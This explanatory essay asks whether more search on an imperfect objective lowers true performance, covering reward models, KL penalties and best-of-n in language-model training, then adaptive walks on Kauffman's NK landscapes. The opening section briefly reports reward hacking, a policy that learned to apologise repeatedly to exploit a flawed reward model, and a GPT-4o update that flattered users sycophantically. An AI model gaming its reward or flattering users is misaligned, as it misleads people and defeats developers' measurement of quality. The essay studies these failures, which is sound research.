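# Does more search on an imperfect objective lower true performance? NK landscapes and learned reward models

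## Proxy objectives, true performance and what counts as search effort

Over-optimisation can occur when people improve a system against a score that only approximates what they want. At first the score and the true quality rise together, but later the score keeps rising while the quality falls. Much of the research concerns language models. Developers train one network to imitate human judgements of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat the effect as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It remains unclear whether more search on an imperfect score lowers true performance in general, and what causes the fall when it happens.

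Training a model against a learned score for too long may leave it worse than an earlier version, without the training score showing the decline, while stopping too soon misses further improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and in systems that only pick the best of several answers. Users sometimes notice the results, as in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, links such behaviour to preference data that overweight supportive or confident answers and underweight accurate ones.

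### What people want and what they can measure

The true objective is what the person in charge of the search wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy objective is the measurable score that the search tries to increase instead.

Several substitutions can separate a proxy objective from true performance, and each introduces some error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers wanted short summaries of Reddit posts that were as good as possible by their own judgement. They had no time to compare enough summaries themselves, so they hired labellers and trained a network to predict the labellers' choices. In an earlier project, labellers had approved of summaries that the researchers in charge thought fairly poor. The 2020 labellers, who were instructed more closely, agreed with the researchers on about 77% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with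 one another on only about 73%, so even the true objective was slightly imprecise.

The labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), judged answers to prompts that mostly came from other people, and they could misread what those people had meant. Gao and colleagues distinguish this further gap, between labels and human intent, from the mismatch between a reward model and its labels. Their experiments replace the human judge with a second reward model, so they capture only the mismatch between model and labels.

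### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that scores an answer to a prompt. Developers usually build it by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. They train it on comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer on a scale.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects scores with comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

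P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 0.73, and a lead of three points raises it to 0.95. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the labellers' actual choices probable. The loss for each comparison is −ln P(chosen over rejected), which is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yielded between 6 and 36 pairs, and the reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts.

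The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result, and a score of 4 means nothing on its own. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the answers its labellers wrote scored zero on average.

The formula also rests on assumptions about people's preferences, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive, a single number captures the worth of an answer, only the difference between two numbers matters, and it makes no difference who is judging. Real preferences often break these assumptions. Limited data and limited networks add further errors, some of them systematic. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gave it the higher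 score only 62.6% of the time. A search that maximizes such a score may therefore lengthen summaries beyond what readers want.

### Fine-tuning against the score

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The reference policy is the model that fine-tuning starts from, normally one that developers have already trained on example answers.

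The training loop starts with a prompt from a dataset. The policy generates an answer, and the reward model scores the whole answer. An algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the loop repeats with another prompt. In the simplest version, the reward model stays fixed. No human checks the scores during the loop, so the policy is trained on any errors the reward model makes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had started giving high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise repeatedly, and the training run collapsed.

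Developers usually restrain the loop with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The quantity they maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and KL a measure of the difference between the two (defined below). The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for having one: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model trained.

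*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the exact solution to this objective. The optimal policy re-weights the reference policy by the score, giving each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). A large β leaves the reference almost unchanged. As β shrinks, probability concentrates on the answers the reward model scores highest, even if those answers are not actually better. Real training only approximates this solution.

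### Three measures of search effort

"More search" can mean several things, most simply more steps. In a walk across a landscape of possible designs, a step changes one part of the design. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a step is one update of the policy's weights. Step counts are hard to compare, because a thousand updates under a strong penalty may leave the policy much closer to its starting point than a thousand updates under a weak one.

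Search effort can also be measured by the number of candidates. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy generates n answers and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The model's weights do not change. With n = 1 there is no search, and a larger n optimizes the score more strongly. Lambert notes that chat products apply related techniques in their "Pro" tiers, which use extra computation on an answer.

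Researchers on reward models most often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved and takes no account of how it got there:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over answers y of π(y) · ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The natural logarithm makes the unit a nat. Beirami and colleagues use a toy case that makes the definition concrete. Suppose only two answers exist, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and the reward model scores one above the other. Best-of-2 misses the higher-scoring answer only if both samples miss it, which happens a quarter of the time. The new policy is therefore 3/4 and 1/4, and

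KL = 3/4 · ln(3/4 ÷ 1/2) + 1/4 · ln(1/4 ÷ 1/2) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

Much of the literature computes the KL of best-of-n with a shortcut, ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that the shortcut is an upper bound and not an equality. In the two-answer case the difference is large:

| n | Probability of the higher-scoring answer | Exact KL (nats) | Shortcut (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
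| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.668 | 1.204 |

The exact value cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, because the most a policy can do is always give the same one of two equally likely answers. The shortcut grows without limit as n increases. It is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that n samples rarely contain a repeat, as is usually the case for long texts. For such texts, best-of-1,000 comes to about 5.9 nats and best-of-60,000 to about 10, so taking 60 times as many samples adds only about four nats.

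KL depends on the direction of the comparison, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the example, swapping the reference and best-of-2 policies in the formula gives 0.144 nats instead of 0.131. The usual direction heavily penalises a policy for favouring answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

Researchers also cap the KL instead of penalising it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat this cap as the optimisation effort, and the policy maximises the proxy subject to a KL of at most D nats. (They call the cap K, but D is used here because K has another meaning in the NK model.) In their set-up, nobody observes the true reward, and the proxy comes from a finite number of comparisons. They ask how large a cap a given amount of data can justify.

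Measuring search in nats of KL is convenient and orders runs sensibly within one method, but equal KL does not mean equal search across methods. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, such as switching to different but equally good phrasing, which increases KL without increasing the reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

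### Three claims that sound alike

People who discuss hard search problems often run together three claims that need different evidence.

Search can get stuck early. A searcher that accepts only improvements stops when no available step raises the score, which may be far below the best possible result. Its score rises with effort and then stays flat, so further effort is wasted but does no harm.

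Another claim is that more interactions between the parts of a design lower the peaks that search reaches. This is a comparison between different problems. A searcher may end up lower on a problem with many interactions than on one with few, even if it went uphill at every step on both.

Over-optimisation means that more search on the same problem, with the same proxy, lowers true performance. Aouad and colleagues define it as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. Establishing it requires measuring the true objective at several levels of effort with everything else held constant. A disappointing final result from a single run is not enough. A stuck searcher may need a restart or larger steps, whereas an over-optimised policy needed less search or a better proxy.

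The gap between proxy and true performance can also widen without true performance falling. If the proxy goes from 1 to 3 while true quality goes from 1 to 2, the proxy overstates the improvement, but the search has still helped. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an intermediate case, in which a change to a prompt raised a measure called rationale alignment from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking wording, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

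More search on an imperfect proxy does not always lower true performance either. The effect depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that search moves towards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the simplest example of a harmless error. A proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant has the wrong value for every answer but still ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n loses nothing by using it. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward only approximates what people want. That seems fair as a warning to practitioners, but it is too strong as a general claim about proxies.

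Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones from the same task. An over-optimised policy may earn high proxy scores even on prompts it has never seen, but those scores measure the wrong thing.

A search that accepts only improvements cannot lower its score on a fixed objective, so more search cannot by itself explain a fall in true performance. The objective may differ from true performance, the search may abandon a good starting point, or it may fail to keep the best solution it found.

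Stuart Kauffman's NK model is a random fitness function on strings of N sites, in which each site's contribution depends on K other sites. It is a natural place to look for an explanation because its objective is known exactly and a single parameter, K, controls how strongly the sites interact. A language model's answer also consists of many choices whose value depends on one another. If such interactions were enough to make longer search end in worse results, the effect should appear in the NK model, without a reward model or human judge.

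## Adaptive walks and local peaks on NK landscapes

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement across a landscape. Each possible genotype is a point, its neighbours are the genotypes one mutation away, and its height is its fitness. Nobody knew what such a landscape looked like for real organisms, because genes interact in ways too complicated to measure. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, assigned fitness values at random instead. *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) studied landscapes in which every genotype has an independent random fitness. *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Kauffman and Weinberger, 1989) analysed the NK model, a family of landscapes with an adjustable amount of interaction, and used it to describe how antibodies improve during an immune response.

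A string in the model has N sites, each in state 0 or 1, which makes 2^N possible strings. Every site contributes to fitness, and its contribution depends on its own state and on the states of K other sites. Those K + 1 sites can take 2^(K+1) combinations of states. For each combination the modeller draws a random number between 0 and 1 and enters it in that site's table. The tables then stay fixed, and the fitness of a string x is the average of its contributions:

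F(x) = (1/N) · [f_1(x) + f_2(x) + ... + f_N(x)].

With N = 100 and K = 2, 800 random numbers determine the fitness of about 10^30 strings. K ranges from 0, where sites do not interact, to N − 1, where every site affects every contribution. The modeller also chooses which K sites affect a given site, usually its neighbours along the string or K sites picked at random.

### A three-site landscape worked by hand

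Take N = 3 and K = 1, with the sites in a ring. Site 1's contribution depends on sites 1 and 2, site 2's on sites 2 and 3, and site 3's on sites 3 and 1. Each table has four entries. Suppose the random draws are these:

| Own state, partner's state | Site 1 (partner: site 2) | Site 2 (partner: site 3) | Site 3 (partner: site 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
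| 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the string 110, site 1 is in state 1 and so is its partner, which gives 0.9. Site 2 is in state 1 and its partner in state 0, which gives 0.5. Site 3 is in state 0 and its partner, site 1, in state 1, which gives 0.3. The sum is 1.7 and the fitness 0.567. The same look-up gives all eight values:

| String | Contributions | Fitness | Neighbours with higher fitness |
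|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5 | 0.600 | none |
| 001 | 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 | 0.367 | 000, 011, 101 |
| 010 | 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.433 | 000, 011, 110 |
| 011 | 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.3 | 0.467 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.3 | 0.400 | 000, 101, 110 |
| 101 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.9 | 0.433 | 111 |
| 110 | 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3 | 0.567 | 111 |
| 111 | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 | 0.867 | none |

Changing site 1 from 0 to 1 lowers fitness from 0.600 to 0.400 if the other two sites are both 0, but raises it from 0.467 to 0.867 if they are both 1. Biologists call it epistasis when one site's effect depends on the states of others. Epistasis gives this landscape two local peaks, 000 and 111, which are strings with no better neighbour.

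An adaptive walk changes one site at a time and accepts only improvements. A walk starting from 100, which has a fitness of 0.400, can improve by moving to any of its three neighbours. If it always takes the best neighbour, it moves to 000 and stops at 0.600, since every neighbour of 000 is lower. If it moves to 110 or 101 instead, it goes on to 111 and finishes at 0.867. If it picks among the three improvements at random, the average final fitness is 0.778.

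### Why accepted steps never lower fitness

A walk moves from x to a neighbour y only if F(y) > F(x), so fitness rises at every step and no string can occur twice. Since there are only 2^N strings, the walk must end, and it can end only at a local peak. Further search from there changes neither the string nor its fitness, because no neighbour has higher fitness.

This argument does not depend on K or on the random tables. It holds for any function, however rugged, as long as the function stays fixed during the search and the searcher evaluates it without error. (A search that sometimes accepts losses can move to a lower-scoring string, but the best string it has recorded cannot get worse.) The guarantee does not extend to a true objective that the searcher never evaluates.

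### No interaction and full interaction

At K = 0 each site has two possible contributions to fitness, and which one is larger doesn't depend on the other sites. The landscape therefore has a single peak, with every site in its better state. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the peak has a mean fitness of 2/3. A random starting string has about half its sites in the worse state, so the average walk is N/2 steps long. Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with N = 96 gave 48.8 steps and a final fitness of 0.66.

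Drossel, in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, calculates the speed of this climb when each proposal flips one site at random. The expected number of wrong sites shrinks by a factor of e for every N proposals. With N = 100, a walk starts with about 50 wrong sites and a fitness of 0.500. After 100 proposals it has about 18 wrong sites and a fitness of 0.605, after 200 about 7 and 0.644, and after 500 fewer than one and 0.666. On this easiest landscape, more search raises fitness quickly at first and hardly at all later, but does not lower it.

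At K = N − 1 every contribution depends on every site. Changing one site therefore replaces all N contributions with fresh random numbers, and a string's fitness carries no information about its neighbours' fitness. A string is a local peak if it has the highest of N + 1 independent values, its own and those of its N neighbours. By symmetry the probability is 1/(N + 1), so the expected number of peaks is

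2^N / (N + 1).

The formula gives an average of two peaks for N = 3, about 3,855 for N = 16, and about 1.3 × 10^28 for N = 100. Kauffman and Weinberger counted an average of 4,370 for N = 16 and could not explain the difference. The formula is exact for independent values, so the excess probably came from the simulation.

The height of these peaks follows from the averaging in the definition of fitness. A single random number between 0 and 1 has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. An average of N such numbers has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(12N), and for large N its distribution is close to a normal curve. The highest of N + 1 draws from a normal curve lies roughly √(2 ln(N + 1)) standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the standard deviation gives Drossel's estimate of a typical peak:

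1/2 + √(ln(N + 1) / (6N)).

For N = 100, ln 101 is 4.615, the square root of 4.615/600 is 0.088, and the peak height is 0.588. For N = 1,000, ln 1,001 is 6.909, the square root of 6.909/6,000 is 0.034, and the peak height is 0.534. The landscape for the longer string has vastly more peaks, and a typical one is barely better than a random string.

These figures are slightly too high. The formula uses 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, but the highest of 101 normal draws averages about 2.5, which puts a typical peak at 0.572 for N = 100. Walks end on peaks that are a little better than typical, which partly offsets this error. For N = 96, the formula gives 0.589, and Kauffman and Weinberger's simulated walks ended at 0.58.

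Walks on these landscapes are very short. Kauffman and Levin argued that a step to a randomly picked better neighbour lands, on average, halfway between the current rank and the top. Each step therefore halves the share of neighbours that are still better and doubles the wait for the next improvement. After about log2(N) steps, hardly any better neighbours are left and the walk ends. They offered log2(N) as an upper bound, because their calculation starts from the worst string and ignores the variation around the average. The usual figure is now ln(N). Each step multiplies the share of better strings by a random factor between 0 and 1 whose natural logarithm averages −1, so the share typically shrinks by a factor of e. For N = 96 the two estimates are 6.6 and 4.6 steps, and the simulated walks took 5.1.

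### How the choice of step changes the walk

Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, compared three rules for climbing. The random rule picks any better neighbour with equal probability, the greedy rule takes the best neighbour, and the reluctant rule takes the smallest available improvement. Nowak and Krug also describe a "natural" rule, which chooses each improvement with a probability proportional to its size. This rule is the most realistic for biology, but they left it out of their simulations because its behaviour depends on the distribution of fitness values and not just on their order.

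On fully random landscapes, K = N − 1, the results for long strings are:

| Rule | Mean number of steps | Steps at N = 100 | Mean rank of the final peak at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | e − 1 | 1.7 | top 0.40% of strings |
| Random | about ln(N) | 4.6 | top 0.62% |
| Reluctant | N/2 | 50 | top 1% |

A greedy walk takes fewer than two steps on average, however long the string is, and finishes highest. The reluctant walk is about thirty times as long at N = 100 and ends on a peak of only ordinary height, so a longer walk does not imply a better result. The number of steps is also a poor measure of search effort, because the greedy rule evaluates all N neighbours before each move. At N = 100, its 1.7 steps and the final check that no neighbour is better take about 270 evaluations.

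The order can reverse on landscapes with intermediate K. When Nowak and Krug assigned the interacting sites at random, the reluctant walk reached the highest fitness and the greedy walk the lowest for some values of K. The three-site example shows how this can happen, because the best first step from 100 leads straight to the lower peak. Reluctant walks on such landscapes can take several times N steps, so each site flips back and forth several times, even though every step raises fitness.

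Walk length was useful to Kauffman and Weinberger because biologists can observe it. Antibodies collect six to eight mutations as they mature. Kauffman and Weinberger treated a mature antibody as a local peak and found that the model needs a K of about 40 to produce walks of that length. They acknowledged that it was unknown whether mature antibodies are local peaks.

Whether a string is a local peak also depends on how many sites a walker can change in one step. If it can change one or two, a peak has to be fitter than N(N + 1)/2 other strings instead of N. For a fully random landscape with N = 16, Kauffman and Levin's formula then gives 478 expected peaks, down from 3,855, but the walker has 136 candidates to check around each string instead of 16. They also saw a benefit from larger steps when searching for a short route through 100 cities. Search that swapped one pair of cities at a time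 stalled after about 60 improvements, whereas search with two or three swaps at once kept finding better routes. With four swaps, search slowed down again, because large jumps throw away most of what it has already found.

### Between the extremes

The most instructive landscapes lie between K = 0 and K = N − 1. Kauffman and Weinberger ran uphill walks on 100 landscapes for each combination of N and K. Their averages for N = 96 were:

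| K | Final fitness, interacting sites adjacent | Final fitness, interacting sites random | Steps, interacting sites random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 48.8 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 44.5 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 34.7 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 21.6 |
| 24 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 16.0 |
| 48 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 9.3 |
| 96 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 5.1 |

K cannot exceed N − 1, so the last row represents the fully random case. A little interaction raises final fitness, from 0.66 at K = 0 to about 0.71 at K between 2 and 4, but fitness falls as K increases further. The standard deviations are about 0.02, so with 100 landscapes per entry the rise is much too large to be chance. Bull (2020), in *Exploring Distributed Control with the NK Model*, found the same rise and fall with N = 20 and N = 100, using walks of 5,000 proposals.

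The rise occurs because a larger K gives each site a larger table, whose best entry is higher on average. The best entry averages 2/3 at K = 0, where the table has two entries; 4/5 at K = 1, where it has four; and 8/9 at K = 2, where it has eight. The score a string would get if every site had its best entry therefore rises with K. But interaction between sites also creates conflicts, because the state that suits one site's table may be wrong for another's. While K is small, a walk can resolve most of the conflicts and still benefit from the larger tables. As K grows, each change disturbs more contributions, and the conflicts outweigh this benefit.

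The number of peaks rises steadily with K. For N = 16, Kauffman and Weinberger counted an average of 26 at K = 2, 184 at K = 4 and 1,109 at K = 8. In *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes*, Reia and Fontanari (2016) examined a single landscape with N = 16 and K = 5 and found 296 maxima among its 65,536 strings, or one in every 221. The 295 lower maxima averaged 81% of the fitness of the highest, while all strings averaged 60%. Since the average string has a fitness of about 0.5, the highest peak must have had a fitness near 0.83 and the average lower peak near 0.68. An adaptive walk on this landscape will very probably miss the best string but still end at a much higher fitness than it started with.

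Kauffman and Weinberger report that at K = 2 the highest peaks lie close to one another and attract walks from the largest regions, a pattern that Kauffman calls the Massif Central. Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, illustrate it with a simulated landscape of N = 256 and K = 1, which had nearly 70 trillion local peaks. Two random strings of that length differ at 128 sites on average, but a typical peak differed from the highest one at only 40 to 75 sites, and none differed at more than 120. They suggest this is because at some sites one state is better whatever the states of the neighbouring sites. These sites divide the string into segments that a searcher can solve separately, so a peak with high fitness must agree with the best string on most segments.

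Kauffman and Weinberger's walks at K = 8 took 27.7 steps when the interacting sites were adjacent and 34.7 when they were random, which casts some doubt on their view that the choice hardly matters. Nowak and Krug found that random interactions consistently give the longest walks and the highest final fitness, while separate blocks of interacting sites give the shortest walks and the lowest final fitness. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, showed that the number of peaks grows differently for adjacent and random interactions even when K is large. The hump in final fitness appears under all of these patterns, but its height and position vary.

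### The complexity catastrophe

Kauffman and Levin noticed in 1987 that as the entities under selection become more complex, the peaks that walks can reach fall towards the average fitness of the whole landscape. Kauffman later called this the complexity catastrophe. More exactly, the fitness of reachable peaks approaches 1/2 as N grows and K grows in proportion to it. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with K equal to N, final fitness fell from 0.66 at N = 8 to 0.65 at 16, 0.63 at 24, 0.60 at 48 and 0.58 at 96. When K stayed at 2, it was 0.70 or 0.71 at all of these sizes, so increasing N did not lower fitness when each site interacted with only a few others.

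People also use the name for the fall in final fitness when N stays the same and K rises. Either way, the comparison is between different landscapes. Final fitness rises and then falls as K increases, but on any one landscape, fitness only rises as a walk continues. Each entry in the table for N = 96 is the average final fitness of walks that began near 0.5 and went up at every step. Stopping a walk early at K = 96 would have left it below 0.58, so early stopping, which works for an over-optimised language model, would lower fitness here.

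The best string does not get worse either. Kauffman and Weinberger suspected this from simulations, and Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, proved it for adjacent interactions with K proportional to N. They drew the contributions from a standard normal distribution and showed that the highest fitness approaches √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, as N grows, whatever the ratio of K to N. On the same scale, a typical local peak on a fully random landscape has an estimated fitness of √(2 ln(N + 1)/N), which is 0.30 for N = 100 and 0.12 for N = 1,000.

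This comparison suggests that the catastrophe is not just an artefact of averaging. A typical local peak achieves about a quarter of the best possible gain at N = 100 but only a tenth at N = 1,000. Fitness is an average of N random numbers, so most strings' fitness values bunch around 1/2 as N grows, but the best string's fitness does not move towards 1/2 in the same way. Measured in standard deviations, however, local peaks stand further above the mean at N = 1,000 than at N = 100.

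Chen and Tang also found exponentially many strings close to the best fitness, and two such strings can differ at about half their sites. Among the fittest of these, no series of small changes leads from one to another without losing fitness on the way. Small uphill steps rarely reach such good strings, even though many exist.

Much of what is known about the model comes from simulation, but some results have been proved. For fixed K, Durrett and Limic proved that the number of local peaks grows exponentially with N and that most peaks on a large landscape have about the same height. For K = 1 with contributions uniform between 0 and 1, their bounds imply that each added site multiplies the expected number of peaks by between 1.14 and 1.21. *More rigorous results on the Kauffman–Levin model of evolution* (Limic and Pemantle, 2004) extends the estimates to K that grows without limit. If K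 is a fraction α of N and the contributions are normal, the chance that a given string is a peak falls roughly as N^(−1/α), so peaks are rarer when there are fewer interactions. For the height of peaks at large K, Durrett and Limic give only a plausibility argument. If the string consisted of separate blocks of K + 1 sites, each block would be a small fully random landscape, and the average gain per site would be of order √(ln(K + 1)/(K + 1)). This gain does not depend on N, which agrees with the steady 0.70 at K = 2.

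Nowak and Krug warn against reading too much into such formulas, because the formulas describe the average peak. Walks tend to end on unusually high peaks, and a more rugged landscape has more peaks. This may partly explain why final fitness rises with K at first.

Some critics accept the mathematics but doubt that it applies to evolution. *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model* (Solow, Burnetas and colleagues, 1999) traces the catastrophe to the model's mathematical assumptions and denies that evolution makes it inevitable. Drossel adds that real fitness landscapes may be much less rugged than a fully random landscape and may contain many neutral changes, which would let a population drift at constant fitness until it finds an improvement. These objections seem strong. The model assigns random effects to interactions because nobody knows the true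 effects, and the interactions in evolved organisms, like those in designed systems, may well conflict less.

Chanda and Yayavaram (2021), in *Overcoming Complexity Catastrophe*, pose a different challenge by keeping the model and changing the search. They divided a string of 20 sites into four or six groups. Their method accepts a change if it raises the total contribution of the group where it occurs, even if the fitness of the whole string drops, and it reports the best string found. Over 10,000 landscapes with 1,000 proposals each, final fitness fell by about 8% between K = 3 and K = 19 with ordinary uphill search and by about 1% with the new method.

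The improvement is real, but the groups probably explain little of it at K = 19. Ordinary search stops at a peak near 0.64 after a few steps and gains nothing from its remaining proposals. On a landscape where neighbouring strings are unrelated, drawing 1,000 strings at random and keeping the best would reach about 0.70, which would erase most of the 8% loss. The same 1,000 draws would reach only 0.53 at N = 1,000. Chanda and Yayavaram's result does establish that the catastrophe depends on both the landscape and the search rule, and that continued search can recover some of the loss when it isn't stuck.

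### Peaks that take exponentially long to reach

Walks in Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations always ended quickly, after at most about N/2 steps on average. That is typical of landscapes with random tables, but it isn't true of every landscape. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) distinguishes the familiar failure of uphill search, getting stuck on a low peak, from the less familiar one of taking exponentially long to reach any peak, even when there is only one.

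*Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes Artem Kaznatcheev's proof that the NK model is PLS-complete, which means that finding a local peak on an arbitrary NK landscape is as hard as any problem in a large class of local-search problems. The proof translates a known hard problem, weighted 2-SAT, into an NK landscape. In weighted 2-SAT, the task is to set yes-or-no variables to satisfy weighted conditions on pairs of them. Kaznatcheev gave each variable and each condition its own site. A condition's contribution depends on its own site and those of its two variables, so K = 2 is enough. Most researchers believe that no algorithm solves all problems in this class in a time that grows only polynomially with their size. If they are right, no fast method, whether or not it works by climbing, can find a local peak on every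 NK landscape.

Kaznatcheev also showed how to build landscapes on which a greedy walk is extremely long. Given a landscape on which the walk takes k steps to reach the peak, his construction adds two sites and produces a landscape on which it takes 2(k + 1) steps. Starting with two sites and two steps, the walk takes 6 steps with four sites, 14 with six and 30 with eight. With m sites it takes 2^(m/2 + 1) − 2 steps. That is about 2.1 million steps for 40 sites and about 2.3 × 10^15 for 100 sites, which would take a computer about 71 years at a million steps per second. With 100 sites, the peak differs from the starting string at no more than 100 sites, but the walk keeps undoing and redoing earlier changes because each of these steps is an improvement at the time.

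*Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) traces the idea of doubling a walk by adding variables to Klee and Minty, who in the 1970s constructed a cube in d dimensions on which a standard optimisation rule visits all 2^d corners before it reaches the only peak. Later papers examine how simple the interactions can be while still allowing such long walks. *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (Cohen, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) finds that greedy walks can be exponentially long even when treewidth, a measure of how tangled the interactions are, is only 7 (a tree has treewidth 1). *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* constructs simple landscapes on which every uphill route is exponentially long, so no choice of step rule helps. By contrast, *Vertex cover number of valued constraints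 is a structural parameter* (2026) shows that greedy and random uphill search are both efficient on landscapes where every interaction involves at least one of a small set of variables.

These are carefully constructed worst cases, and the averages for random tables still hold, but they show that additional search isn't always wasted. A walker on a random NK landscape soon reaches a peak, after which all proposals are useless. But on one of Kaznatcheev's landscapes, the walker is still improving when time runs out, and every additional step would have raised its fitness.

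## NK simulations in which more exploration lowers final performance

An uphill walk avoids losses only because the searcher can check each option before moving to it. Firms often can't do this. A company may have to install a new production system to find out how well it works with existing products, and if the results are worse, the company has already given up the better arrangement. *Search, Failure, and the Value of Moderate Patience* (Baumann, 2010) uses the NK model to study such firms. The simulated firms observe their true performance exactly, yet those that tolerate failure the longest don't perform best.

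### Baumann's patience rule

Each simulated firm makes eight yes-or-no decisions, which are the sites of an NK landscape with N = 8 and K = 4. In each period the firm picks at random one of the eight neighbours of its current string. If it has tried that neighbour before, it remembers the neighbour's fitness and moves only if that fitness is higher than its current one. If it hasn't, it must move there to learn the fitness.

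A firm's patience is the number of trials below its best result so far that it will tolerate before it goes back to its best string. A new best result resets the count. A firm with a patience of 1 goes back after every failed trial, whereas a firm with a patience of 100 can explore for much longer before going back. The search ends when the firm knows it is on a local peak.

Baumann gave firms a patience of 1, 5, 10 or 100 and no prior knowledge, and ran them on 1,000 random landscapes for 1,000 periods, by which time every firm had reached a peak. Firms with a patience of 1 improved fastest but soon levelled off. Firms with a patience of 5 or 10 took longer and ended higher. Firms with a patience of 100 explored more of the landscape than those with a patience of 5 or 10, but improved more slowly and ended lower.

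"More search" here means more patience, not a longer run. Even at a patience of 100, average performance improved over the run, so stopping early would not have helped. The loss appears only when these firms are compared with less patient firms on the same landscapes.

### How a patient firm loses a good string

The three-site example is small enough to follow move by move. Its two peaks are 111, with a fitness of 0.867, and 000, with a fitness of 0.600. Suppose a firm with a patience of 100 starts at 111, the best string, and knows nothing about the others. One possible run is:

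| Move | Reason for moving | Fitness after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 111 to 011 | untried | 0.467 |
| 011 to 001 | untried | 0.367 |
| 001 to 000 | untried | 0.600 |
| 000 to 100 | untried | 0.400 |
| 100 to 000 | known to be better | 0.600 |
| 000 to 010 | untried | 0.433 |
| 010 to 000 | known to be better | 0.600 |

The firm now knows that all three neighbours of 000 are worse, so it stops there. It has made only five failed trials, far too few for it to return to 111.

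A firm with a patience of 1 would have tried each neighbour of 111, gone back each time and stayed at 0.867. But if it had started at 000, it would have ended at 0.600. A firm with a patience of 3 can start at 000, pass through 100 and 110, and reach 111 on its third trial. On the route in the table, a firm with a patience of 3 would have gone back to 111 after the third move.

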